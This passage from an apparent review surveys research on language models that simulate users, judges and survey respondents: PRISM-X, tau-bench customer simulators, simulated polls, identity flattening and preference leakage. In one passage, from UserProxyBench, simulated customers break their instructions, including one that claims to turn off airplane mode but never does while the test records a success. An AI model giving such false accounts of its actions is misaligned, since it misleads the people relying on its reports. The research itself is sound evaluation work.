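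Evidence is mixed on whether simulated judges are less accurate for some social groups. Peng and colleagues' twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. Jia and colleagues found little difference by age, gender or type of household. In the interview study, the gap in accuracy between political groups was 7.9 points when the simulations used demographics and 5.2 points when they used interviews and surveys. But the groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they answered the same questions two weeks apart. When a judge does worse for one group, a retest can show whether that group's answers are less stable.

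## Testing simulated users against the people they imitate

Most judges in the last two sections read existing answers. A simulated user also has to write the questions and react to the replies, so it can differ from the person it represents before it judges anything. PRISM-X, which Kirk and colleagues released in May 2026, tests both jobs directly by putting real people and their simulated counterparts through the same experiment.

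### What the real people preferred

The experiment brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Kirk and colleagues had used the PRISM ratings to build personalised chatbots, and wanted to know whether the people concerned would prefer them. Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

- **Generic:** Llama 3.1 8B, as Meta released it.
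- **Pooled:** the same model after further training on the preferences of all PRISM participants together.
- **Individually tuned:** the same model trained on the same preferences, plus a short learned code for each participant, which the system places before that person's message.
- **Prompted:** the 8B model or its larger 70B version, with a description of the participant in the prompt. Some descriptions contained only demographics, and others added GPT-4o's summary of the person's past preferences.

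Participants completed four rounds, each on a different topic: anything at all, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote an opening message, saw four models' answers side by side and picked the one they liked most. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100.

| Model | Picked after the first answer | Odds of being ranked first, relative to generic | Rating, relative to generic | Length of first answer |
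|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | 1.70 | +5.8 | 355 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.60 | +4.3 | 355 characters |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1.00 | 0 | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 | 262 characters |

People preferred both models trained on PRISM. But they rated the individually tuned model only about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled model, and their rankings showed no reliable difference between the two. Most of the benefit came from learning what PRISM's participants like in general.

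Describing the person in the prompt made a model less popular than the generic one. Outdated descriptions probably don't explain this, since 92% of participants said the instructions they had written for a chatbot two years earlier still reflected what they wanted. The prompted models wrote shorter answers, and each extra 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being picked. After adjusting for length, the prompted models matched the generic one in the choices and rankings but were rated two points lower. Kirk and colleagues used small models and did not optimise the prompts, so better prompting might change the result.

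Participants also gave higher ratings to answers that were specific, flattering or companionable, even after the researchers accounted for length. Training on PRISM had increased all three qualities in the models' answers.

### Giving GPT-4o the same task

For the simulation, GPT-4o received each participant's demographics, their description of their values and their instructions for how a chatbot should behave, but not their past ratings. It then ranked the four models in two conditions.

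In the *transcript condition*, GPT-4o read the person's four real conversations from a round and ranked the models as that person would. In the *conversation condition*, it saw only the topic instructions for the round. It wrote its own opening message, talked to each model for as many turns as the person had, and then ranked them.

The transcript condition is easier, partly because the transcripts may contain clues to which model the person preferred. People could talk for longer to a model they liked, or thank it for a good reply. These clues are probably weak, because the model a person spoke to first or most was often not the one they said they preferred.

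The results below cover 1,855 rounds by 497 people.

| Source of the ranking | Favourite named correctly | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 25% | 0 |
| The most popular order, given to everyone | 31% to 33% | about 0.18 |
| GPT-4o, conversation condition | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, transcript condition | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

The second row is the majority baseline, which always ranks the individually tuned model first, followed by pooled, generic and prompted. It names the right favourite whenever a person ranked the individually tuned model first. The estimated share of such cases is 31% under one of the study's statistical models, while the odds in the earlier table imply 33%.

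The baseline's tau depends on the share p of people who put each pair of models in the popular order. By the study's estimates, p runs from 51% for the two trained models to 65% for the individually tuned model against the prompted one. Each pair contributes 2p − 1, and the average over the six pairs is

(0.02 + 0.18 + 0.30 + 0.16 + 0.28 + 0.14) / 6 = 0.18.

When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it named the favourite about as often as this rule would, but ranked the four models less accurately. When it had the real transcripts, it beat the rule, closing roughly a fifth of the gap between the rule and people's own consistency in naming the favourite, and about a tenth of the gap on tau.

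### What self-consistency means here

The last row of the table comes from a single session, not a retest. Participants ranked the four models and then rated them, and Kirk and colleagues compared the ranking with the order implied by the ratings. Nearly a third of the rankings had a different favourite from the ratings. A retest weeks later would probably show less agreement, because the conversations would no longer be fresh in participants' memory.

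For the conversation condition, 68.8% is also the wrong target, because GPT-4o held one set of conversations and had to match the person's verdict on another. A real person who talked to the four models again about something else might choose a different favourite. Each participant ranked the same four models in four rounds, so researchers could use the released data to measure how often a person's favourite changes. That figure would be a fairer standard for a simulated user that chooses its own topics.

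### Why a correlation of 0.99 says little

GPT-4o did much better on the overall ranking. Kirk and colleagues combined all the rankings into one strength score per model, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry method. The scores from GPT-4o's rankings correlated with those from people's rankings at 0.99 in the transcript condition and 0.98 in the conversation condition.

Each of these correlations is computed from only four pairs of numbers. People's scores were 0.31 for the individually tuned model, 0.30 for pooled, 0.22 for generic and 0.17 for prompted. If a simulator swapped the first two scores, the correlation would still be 0.99. If it also swapped the last two, getting both close comparisons wrong, the correlation would still be 0.81. A high value mainly shows that the simulator put the two trained models above the other two.

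The transcript condition swapped the top two models, which is a small error because people were almost evenly split between them. But this is the comparison that shows whether individual tuning is worthwhile, and a developer who relied on the simulation would have reached the opposite conclusion to the one the human data supported. The conversation condition reproduced the full human order, including the defeat of the prompted models.

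One likely reason for the overall success is that GPT-4o and the participants favoured similar qualities. Longer, specific or flattering answers improved a model's chances equally with both. Kirk and colleagues do not report running GPT-4o without the profiles, so their results can't show how much the profiles contributed.

### Preferring whichever model comes first

The researchers shuffled the order of the models in every round, so a judge with no position bias would rank each position first 25% of the time. These are the actual shares, with the middle two for GPT-4o calculated from the published odds.

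| Position ranked first | People | GPT-4o, transcripts | GPT-4o, own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Second | 23.2% | 28% | 24% |
| Third | 24.1% | 23% | 23% |
| Last | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

In the conversation condition, position influenced GPT-4o's first choices more than people's. A fifth of GPT-4o's first choices would have to change for the four positions to be chosen equally often, compared with 4% of people's. Kirk and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is biased because it reads the four conversations one after another, while people saw them in side-by-side panels.

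Shuffling spreads the bias evenly across the four models, so it largely cancels out in the overall ranking. The bias still distorts the prediction for one person in one round. A developer who needs individual predictions could run each judgement four times, with every conversation appearing once in each position, and average the ranks.

### How simulated conversations differ

GPT-4o often chose different topics than the people it imitated did. It kept returning to familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income, remote work and work-life balance. Only real people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK, topics that a model trained to be cautious tends not to bring up. They also discussed news from after GPT-4o's training data ended.

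Simulated users also resembled one another far more than real people did. The researchers converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between every pair of users on the same topic. Pairs of simulated users were so much closer that the two sets of distances barely overlapped. The difference was largest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most. A chatbot could therefore pass hundreds of simulated conversations about distress without being tested on most of the problems real users would bring.

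GPT-5.4 scored the style of the users' messages from 1 to 10.

| Quality of the user's messages | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and ready agreement | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Treating the chatbot as a companion | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Repeating details from the profile | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Naturalness | 7.3 | 2.3 |

The woman who wants to work fewer hours might type "how do i ask my boss for less hours". A simulated version of her is more likely to write a tidy paragraph mentioning that she is a Catholic nurse who values honesty, and then thank the chatbot for its thoughtful advice. This may be partly due to the prompt, which instructed GPT-4o to reflect its assigned traits and preferences while it chatted. The prompt also called for a casual tone, with little success.

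The differences affected how conversations developed. For the two trained models, Kirk and colleagues used conversations with at least three user messages to estimate how well each side's flattery predicted the other side's next message, allowing for how flattering the other side had already been.

When real people took part, they and the model each responded to flattery with more flattery. If a person's message scored one point higher for flattery, the model's reply scored 0.15 points higher on average, and if the reply scored one point higher, the person's next message scored 0.06 points higher. Simulated users reacted to the model's flattery in the same way, but the model's replies became slightly less flattering when the simulated users' messages became more flattering. A developer who tested only with simulated users could therefore fail to notice that a model and its real users make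 each other more flattering.

When real people talked with models, companionable behaviour from one side also encouraged more of it from the other. Simulated users stayed highly companionable regardless of what the model did, and the model gradually became less companionable.

### Why the tested model behaves differently

On the same ten-point scales, the four models' answers to simulated users were 0.41 points more flattering, 0.85 points more specific and 1.25 points more opinionated than their answers to real users. The answers to simulated users were not longer.

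A language model's answer depends on the text that comes before it. A polished question about universal basic income tends to get a detailed answer with a clear position, while a few words about a bad week at work may get a cautious reply or a question. This can happen even if the model doesn't recognise that a user is simulated.

This creates an error that better judgement cannot remove. In the conversation condition, GPT-4o ranked answers that the real person would probably never have received, so even a judge that knew the person's taste perfectly could rank the models wrongly.

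When Kirk and colleagues started the simulated conversations from the person's real opening message, GPT-4o still identified the person's favourite only about 32% of the time, with a tau of about 0.1. The later messages, or GPT-4o's bias toward the first position, may therefore matter more than the opening topic. But GPT-4o did somewhat better when it was instructed to discuss the person's values (tau of 0.17) than when it could talk about anything (0.06).

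### Simulated customers in agent tests

Developers also use simulated users to test AI agents that carry out tasks, such as changing a flight. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, a language model receives a customer's details and goal and writes the customer's messages. The agent looks up records, follows the company's rules and makes the changes. It succeeds if the final database matches the correct one and, on some tasks, if it has also told the customer what they needed to know. The goal is the same whether a person or a model plays a given customer, so differences in the agent's success come from how the customer behaves and from chance.

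In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks, then gave the role to 31 language models. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful.

Real customers were harder for the agent to serve than customers played by GPT-4o. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. They were polite in 15% of their messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed just a name and postcode, had to try again when the agent could not find the account, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences and finished in three turns.

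Simulated customers also rated the agent higher than the human participants did. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale's length, and its overall performance by 18%. The true gaps could be larger, because the participants were only playing a role and real customers with money at stake might be even less patient.

Deciding what counts as success is also difficult. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and they judged a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. *GAUGE* (2026) likewise found that satisfaction, including that reported by a panel of three people, was unrelated to whether the agent had completed the task. A simulated customer's reviews may therefore match people's and still be a poor measure of whether the agent works.

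### Whose failures the test finds

Changing the simulated customer can shift an agent's score as much as a real improvement to the agent would. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model simulating the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

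They then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. They had set these levels by counting how often a simulated customer succeeded in five runs of each task. Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated customer had never succeeded, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times.

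Some of this mismatch would appear even with a perfect simulator. A task may fail five times in a row partly by chance, so a second group of users would tend to do better on it. Chance explains the shortfall on the middling tasks less well. Over all six levels, the simulated success rate averages 50% by design, compared with 45.2% for the Americans.

The simulation predicted the agent's success rate less accurately for some groups than for others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap was as large for Indian participants as for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

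Simulated and real conversations also fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the real ones. Real conversations more often failed because the customer had misunderstood something or left out part of the request. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and see too little of how it handles confused customers.

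A simulated user can also be faulty in a test that succeeds. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) ran GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer service tasks with seven simulated customers. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the customer. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated customer had broken its instructions.

Most often, the simulated customer gave out information before the agent asked for it. This barely changed the success rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call per successful conversation, so the test no longer checked whether the agent would gather the information itself. In another conversation, the simulated customer said it was turning off its phone's airplane mode but never did, and the test still recorded a success.

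Jain and Sandhu measured whether simulated customers followed their instructions, and their study involved no real customers. A model that scores well follows its instructions but may still not behave like a person. Another language model did the grading, with only a small manual check.

### What newer models and better training change

PRISM-X tested one simulator, the 2024 model GPT-4o with a simple prompt. Kirk and colleagues call this approach widely used but relatively naive. Their results are a good reason to doubt earlier studies that evaluated personalised chatbots in the same way. The results don't show how accurately a current model would predict people's rankings, or whether it would have the same position bias. GPT-4o also worked from a profile alone, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that learn from a person's past choices.

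In the agent tests, newer models seem to keep some of the conversational faults. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of likeness to real users into a score from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best of the 31 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the newer GPT-5.1 scored 73.5. More capable models were more lifelike within the GPT family, but not reliably in the other families. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the more recent models that Jain and Sandhu tested, followed all of its instructions in only 47% of the telecom tasks.

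Telling a model to behave more like a person can make it less realistic. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people, and the overall likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

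Training has produced better results, but not always. Four small models that other researchers had trained to imitate users, including a version of *HumanLM*, scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the same index. Zhou and colleagues think these models struggled to follow the complicated instructions.

*MIMESIS* (2026) trained a simulator to show 13 kinds of realistic user behaviour at suitable points in a conversation. Its likeness score on τ-bench was 80.2, compared with 73.9 for the same training without that step, and there were smaller gains on two other tests. The simulator still behaved normally when the instructions specified none of these behaviours.

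Earlier methods for training user simulators reward matching the one reply a person gave, although the person could have said many other things. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model read the person's history and judge how hard it is to tell the simulated reply from the real one, and they use that judgment as the reward. The resulting simulators beat the earlier methods on chatbot conversations and Reddit discussions, according to both human and model evaluators. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) instead trains a model to write better descriptions of users, with feedback from how a simulator behaves over several turns when it uses them.

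These methods mainly improve how a simulated user talks. That should help with narrow topics, flattery and the changes they cause in the tested model. But as with *HumanLM*, more realistic conversation doesn't show that the simulator can predict which answer someone would prefer. Kirk and colleagues have released the human and simulated data side by side, so developers can run a newer simulator through the same rounds and compare its rankings with people's. They would need to check that the simulator's training data did not include the released answers.

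## Ranking models and estimating group opinion with simulated judges

In PRISM-X, GPT-4o identified a person's favourite model at most 40% of the time, but its overall ranking of the models was close to people's own. Simple arithmetic shows how weak guesses about individuals can produce a correct ranking, and what can make the ranking wrong.

### How weak guesses add up

Suppose a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a judge guesses each person's preference correctly with probability a, whichever answer they prefer. The judge picks A for the A choosers it gets right and the B choosers it gets wrong, so the simulated share for A is

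pa + (1 − p)(1 − a) = 0.5 + 2(p − 0.5)(a − 0.5).

If 60% of people prefer A and the judge is right 60% of the time, the simulated share preferring A is 52%. A still wins, but its lead shrinks from 20 points to 4. With enough judgements, the more popular answer wins as long as the judge's accuracy is above 50%.

This works only if the judge's mistakes are balanced. Suppose B is the longer answer and the judge slightly favours longer answers, so it correctly predicts the choices of 57% of people who choose A and 63% of people who choose B. The simulated share for A drops by 3 points to 49%, and B wins. A test of individual accuracy would probably miss the problem, because accuracy only falls from 60% to 59.4%.

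The next table shows how large a bias against A, in points taken off its simulated share, would produce a tie.

| Judge's accuracy | Simulated share if 60% prefer A | Bias that produces a tie if 60% prefer A | Bias that produces a tie if 52% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 51% | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| 60% | 52% | 2 points | 0.4 points |
| 70% | 54% | 4 points | 0.8 points |
| 80% | 56% | 6 points | 1.2 points |
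| 100% | 60% | 10 points | 2 points |

A more accurate judge can be more biased and still rank two models correctly, but when the models are close, even a small bias can reverse the ranking, however accurate the judge is. Developers often compare two versions of the same chatbot, which may be this close.

A simulated lead is also a poor estimate of the size of the real one, since a judge that picks A for everybody gives A 100% of the vote, however many real people prefer B.

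### When more simulated judges help

If the judge's errors are independent across personas, extra personas make up for low accuracy. When 60% of real people sampled prefer one model, a sample of about 92 is just enough to rule out a tie at 95% confidence. If the judge's errors shrink that share to 52%, ruling out a tie takes about 2,400 personas, which may still cost far less.

Errors that all the personas share do not average out. If one model plays every persona, its bias toward long answers affects every judgement. With the biased judge above, 10,000 personas would give A about 49%, with a 95% interval from 48.0% to just under 50%. The real share, 60%, is far outside that interval. The interval measures only how much the result would change if the developer ran the same model on another 10,000 personas.

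We can express a shared error as a sample size. For a percentage near 50%, a random sample of n people has a standard error of 0.5/√n. If a model's shared error is typically s, adding personas cannot make its estimate more accurate than one from a random sample of 0.25/s² people. For a typical error of 5 percentage points, that is 100 people.

Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, built a simulated poll of Americans. They drew adults from census records, used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each adult's party, ideology and past vote, and had GPT-5.4 give the probability of each answer to 16 questions. The estimates missed the real percentages by an average of 6.8 points with 500 simulated adults and 6.7 points with 5,000. A perfectly random sample of fewer than 40 people would typically be as accurate.

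Combining GPT and Claude models did not help either, which suggests that models from different companies make many of the same errors. Morris and colleagues published the study through Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this result.

### The first simulated samples

Researchers often call a set of simulated respondents a *silicon sample*, a term from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022). Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, short descriptions of real participants in the American National Election Studies and had it complete a sentence about how each person voted.

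| Election | Republican share in the survey | GPT-3's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% |

GPT-3's estimates were fairly close, but the error changed direction between 2016 and 2020, so a correction based on 2016 would have made the 2020 estimate worse. The descriptions also included each person's party and ideology, which already predict most votes. Among independents who leaned towards neither party, GPT-3 matched only 53% of the reported votes in 2020.

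Later researchers were more sceptical. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that models' opinions were closer to those of some demographic groups than others, and Bisbee and colleagues (2024), who found that simulated answers can misrepresent how much opinions vary. Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT rate feelings towards social and political groups from 0 to 100, answering as 7,530 real survey participants. The averages looked reasonable. But when the researchers estimated how traits such as age and party relate to the ratings, 48% of the estimates differed significantly from those based on real answers, and about a third of the differing estimates had the opposite sign.

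ChatGPT's ratings were also too extreme and varied too little. A researcher who used them to plan a study of hostility between the parties would have recruited 33 people, but based on the real ratings, the study would have needed nearly ten times as many.

### How accurate the averages are now

Morris and colleagues' simulated poll did well on questions that pollsters ask constantly. It missed by 2.1 points on approval of President Trump and by 1.8 on which party people would vote for in Congress. But it missed by 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the US strikes in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training data ended. In one of their earlier tests, GPT-5.2 missed by an average of 14.5 points across 52 questions on topics including health care, education and technology.

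In another of their tests, on whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes, GPT-4o-mini's simulated respondents favoured the option that was less popular with real people.

In the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) also found that simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly. The errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

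Election results can be used to check simulated polls without relying on another survey. In 14 US Senate races in 2026, simulated polls missed the gap between the two parties by 8.3 points and averages of real polls missed it by 6.4, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (Both figures are root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.) The simulated polls were not far behind, but a model can draw on a lot of polling and news about Senate races. It has no such information about a new pair of chatbot answers, although it can read the answers themselves.

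Simulation has produced better results in ranking products. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that PyMC Labs developed with the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive. A model writes a simulated customer's reaction to a product idea, and software turns the text into a rating by measuring how closely it resembles a set of reference statements. The test covered 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. When products were ranked by how likely people were to buy them, the simulated rankings reached about 90% of the reliability that human rankings showed on a retest. This figure is normalised and covers one kind of product, but the task is similar to choosing between several chatbots.

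### Why simulated people are too alike

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows one cause. In a test where the correct split was 70% for A and 30% for B, a model picked A in all 200 separate calls. When asked for the percentages, the same model gave the correct split.

A model that always picks the most likely answer for each kind of person turns a 55% majority into 100%. It can also exaggerate differences between groups. If 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer A, the simulated gap is 100 points instead of 10.

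A developer who only needs a group's overall split may therefore do better to ask a model for the percentages than to simulate the members. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports a comparison with 996 Americans in which simulating individuals from demographic profiles produced three times the error of asking the model for the overall result. Prolific recruits people for online studies, so it too has a commercial interest in the question.

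Newer models may not solve the problem. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a study based on experiments with about 208,000 participants. The study found that training a language model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at imitating people, and that this effect has grown with each generation of models.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) studied the variety lost when models answer open questions in place of people. They recruited 3,200 participants from 16 groups, such as Black women, millennials and people with impaired vision, and asked them open questions about subjects like immigration and life in America. Four models available in 2023 answered the same questions while playing members of each group,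 100 times per group.

On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than people's, which the researchers call *flattening*. When they sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, did not fix this. GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers varied in meaning as much as people's.

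Simulated answers can also reflect what outsiders think of a group. People rarely state their own identity when they write online, so much of the text that names a group comes from people outside it. To test for this, Wang and colleagues also had participants write as members of groups they did not belong to. They compared the models' answers with these and with answers from actual group members, using six similarity measures for each of the four models.

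On the question about life in American society, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons when they played people with impaired vision, and in 16 of 24 when they played non-binary people. When GPT-4 played someone with impaired vision, it linked its views on immigration to being unable to see the crowds at the border properly.

Wang and colleagues found flattening but not this outsider effect when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, which is closer to a persona judge's job.

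More information about each person can restore some of the variety in simulated responses. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) simulated attitudes to retirement, and the responses varied more on all four scales when the simulations included people's other survey answers than when they used only demographics.

### Differences between groups

A simulation can match a population's average and spread exactly but still be wrong about the groups within it. In this invented example, equal numbers of younger and older users rate a chatbot's answer from 1 to 7.

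| | Real ratings | Simulated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average among younger users | 4 | 3 |
| Average among older users | 5 | 6 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Overall average | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Overall standard deviation | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The simulated groups are three times as far apart as the real ones, and the members within each group are far too alike. These two errors cancel out in the overall spread of opinion, so a developer has to check each group separately.

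*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the Pew report, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

Morris and colleagues found the opposite error for political parties. Their simulated Republicans and Democrats were both too close to the political center. The average error was 11.7 points for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats, compared with 6.6 for the whole population, where errors in opposite directions partly cancelled.

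The method may explain the difference. GPT-5.4 gave a probability for each answer instead of picking one, which avoids turning 55% into 100%. Separate statistical models also filled in each person's party, ideology and past vote, which could have produced unlikely combinations such as very liberal Republicans. Since the error can go in either direction, a developer can't apply a standard correction.

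Small changes to the prompt also affect the results. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large US election survey and found that the models performed poorly on subgroups and were highly sensitive to prompt wording. *Answering the persona, not the person* found that adding a person's country to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages in a European survey from −0.03 to 0.52.

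### How people's answers fit together

Real people's opinions are often only loosely connected, but simulated people's opinions tend to be too consistent. Schwarz and Wellens's shoppers made the same mistake when they described their spouses' views of political parties as more orderly than their own. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the answers to 52 attitude questions in the 2024 General Social Survey, and found that the simulated answers were not related to one another in the way real people's are.

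Argyle and colleagues had earlier reported that GPT-3's results closely matched the real ones, differing by an average of 0.026 on a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. But in their main test, GPT-3 received a person's real answers to 11 questions and predicted the twelfth. Each association therefore linked a real answer to a simulated one, so the test did not show whether two simulated answers would be related in the way two real answers are.

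*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites research by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) in which a statistical model called a *Gaussian copula* matched the best language model respondents. A Gaussian copula generates artificial respondents from real survey data without using a language model. It reproduces how answers to each question are distributed and how answers to different questions correlate.

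The copula needs real answers to the same questions, so it can't replace a survey. It is useful as a baseline, and *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses it as one. A language model that can't beat the copula adds nothing beyond the patterns already in the human data.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Some of the strongest evidence for simulation comes from experiments that measure how a message or policy changes people's average answers. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. GPT-4 simulated the participants in each condition, and the predicted effect was the difference between conditions in the average simulated answer.

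The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled forecasts by people. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results can't explain it.

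Experiments are well suited to simulation because an error that affects both conditions equally cancels out when you take the difference between them. The error doesn't cancel when a simulated judge compares two chatbot answers, because a preference for long answers helps only the longer one.

Even in experiments, the predicted effects were systematically too large, which a correlation doesn't measure. The predictions were also less accurate in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which test many interventions side by side. Choosing between several competent chatbots is probably more like comparing interventions within a megastudy than predicting effects across unrelated experiments.

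*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) used a language model to predict the outcomes of 276 experiments on real-world behaviour, with 78% accuracy. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, which the model may have seen in training. Accuracy was lower for experiments on complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

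Training on earlier experiments can improve predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. The best model's predicted answer distributions for studies left out of its training were 26% closer to the real ones than those of the same model without this training.

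A simulation that accurately predicts an average effect may still miss how that effect differs between people. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. An interaction would occur, for example, if a new version of a chatbot pleased experienced users but annoyed beginners.

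## Training models on labels from simulated users

A biased simulated judge can rank two models in the wrong order. If a developer trains a model on that judge's labels, the model learns the bias and reproduces it in its responses to users.

### One model in several roles

A developer creates personas, collects pairs of answers, has a persona judge label each pair, trains a model on the labels and evaluates it. A single language model can do most of these steps. The table shows which ones GPT-4 did in *PERSONA*, a testbed by Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024).

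| Step | What the developer does | GPT-4's part in PERSONA |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | Describes the people to simulate | Removed inconsistent profiles and wrote the open-ended details |
| Answer pairs | Collects two answers to each question | Wrote a generic answer, then rewrote it to suit the persona |
| Labels | Has a persona judge choose between them | Playing the persona, chose the rewritten answer 96% of the time |
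| Training | Fits a reward model, or trains the chatbot directly on the labels | None |
| Evaluation | Has a persona judge score the trained model | Judged whether new answers suited the persona |

Suppose GPT-4 wrongly predicts that retired farmers like blunt answers. It writes a blunt answer for a farmer, chooses that answer when it plays the farmer, and later gives a high score to a chatbot that has learned to be blunt with farmers. The evaluation is partly circular because no farmer has confirmed the prediction. The high score still shows that the training worked, since the chatbot learned GPT-4's prediction and applied it to new questions.

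In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge inflates the scores of models related to it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained smaller student models to imitate the answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. GPT-4o and Gemini favoured their own students by 23.6% on the study's measure. A student whose win rate averaged 50% across the two judges would therefore win 61.8% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38.2% of those judged by the other model.

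The bias depends on which models are involved, and between GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it fell to 8.9% when the judges were sister models of the teachers, and to 2.8% when they came from older series by the same companies. It was 5.2% when the teachers only labelled pairs of answers. A pipeline like PERSONA's may show more bias than that, because the same model also writes the preferred answers. The bias was also stronger on subjective questions, which are mostly what persona judges are given.

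The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers. But when the researchers used another model to remove stylistic habits, the effect for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges apparently favour a familiar style even when they can't identify its source.

### AlpacaFarm: rehearsing with simulated labels

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated crowd workers in general rather than particular people. Its models are long out of date, but the experiment separates two uses of simulated labels that developers can easily confuse.

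AlpacaFarm created 13 simulated annotators by varying the underlying model, the wording of the prompt, the worked examples and the number of pairs judged at once. These annotators matched the majority vote of three crowd workers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowd worker did (66%). A single GPT-4 prompt did as well, so accuracy was not the reason for using 13 annotators.

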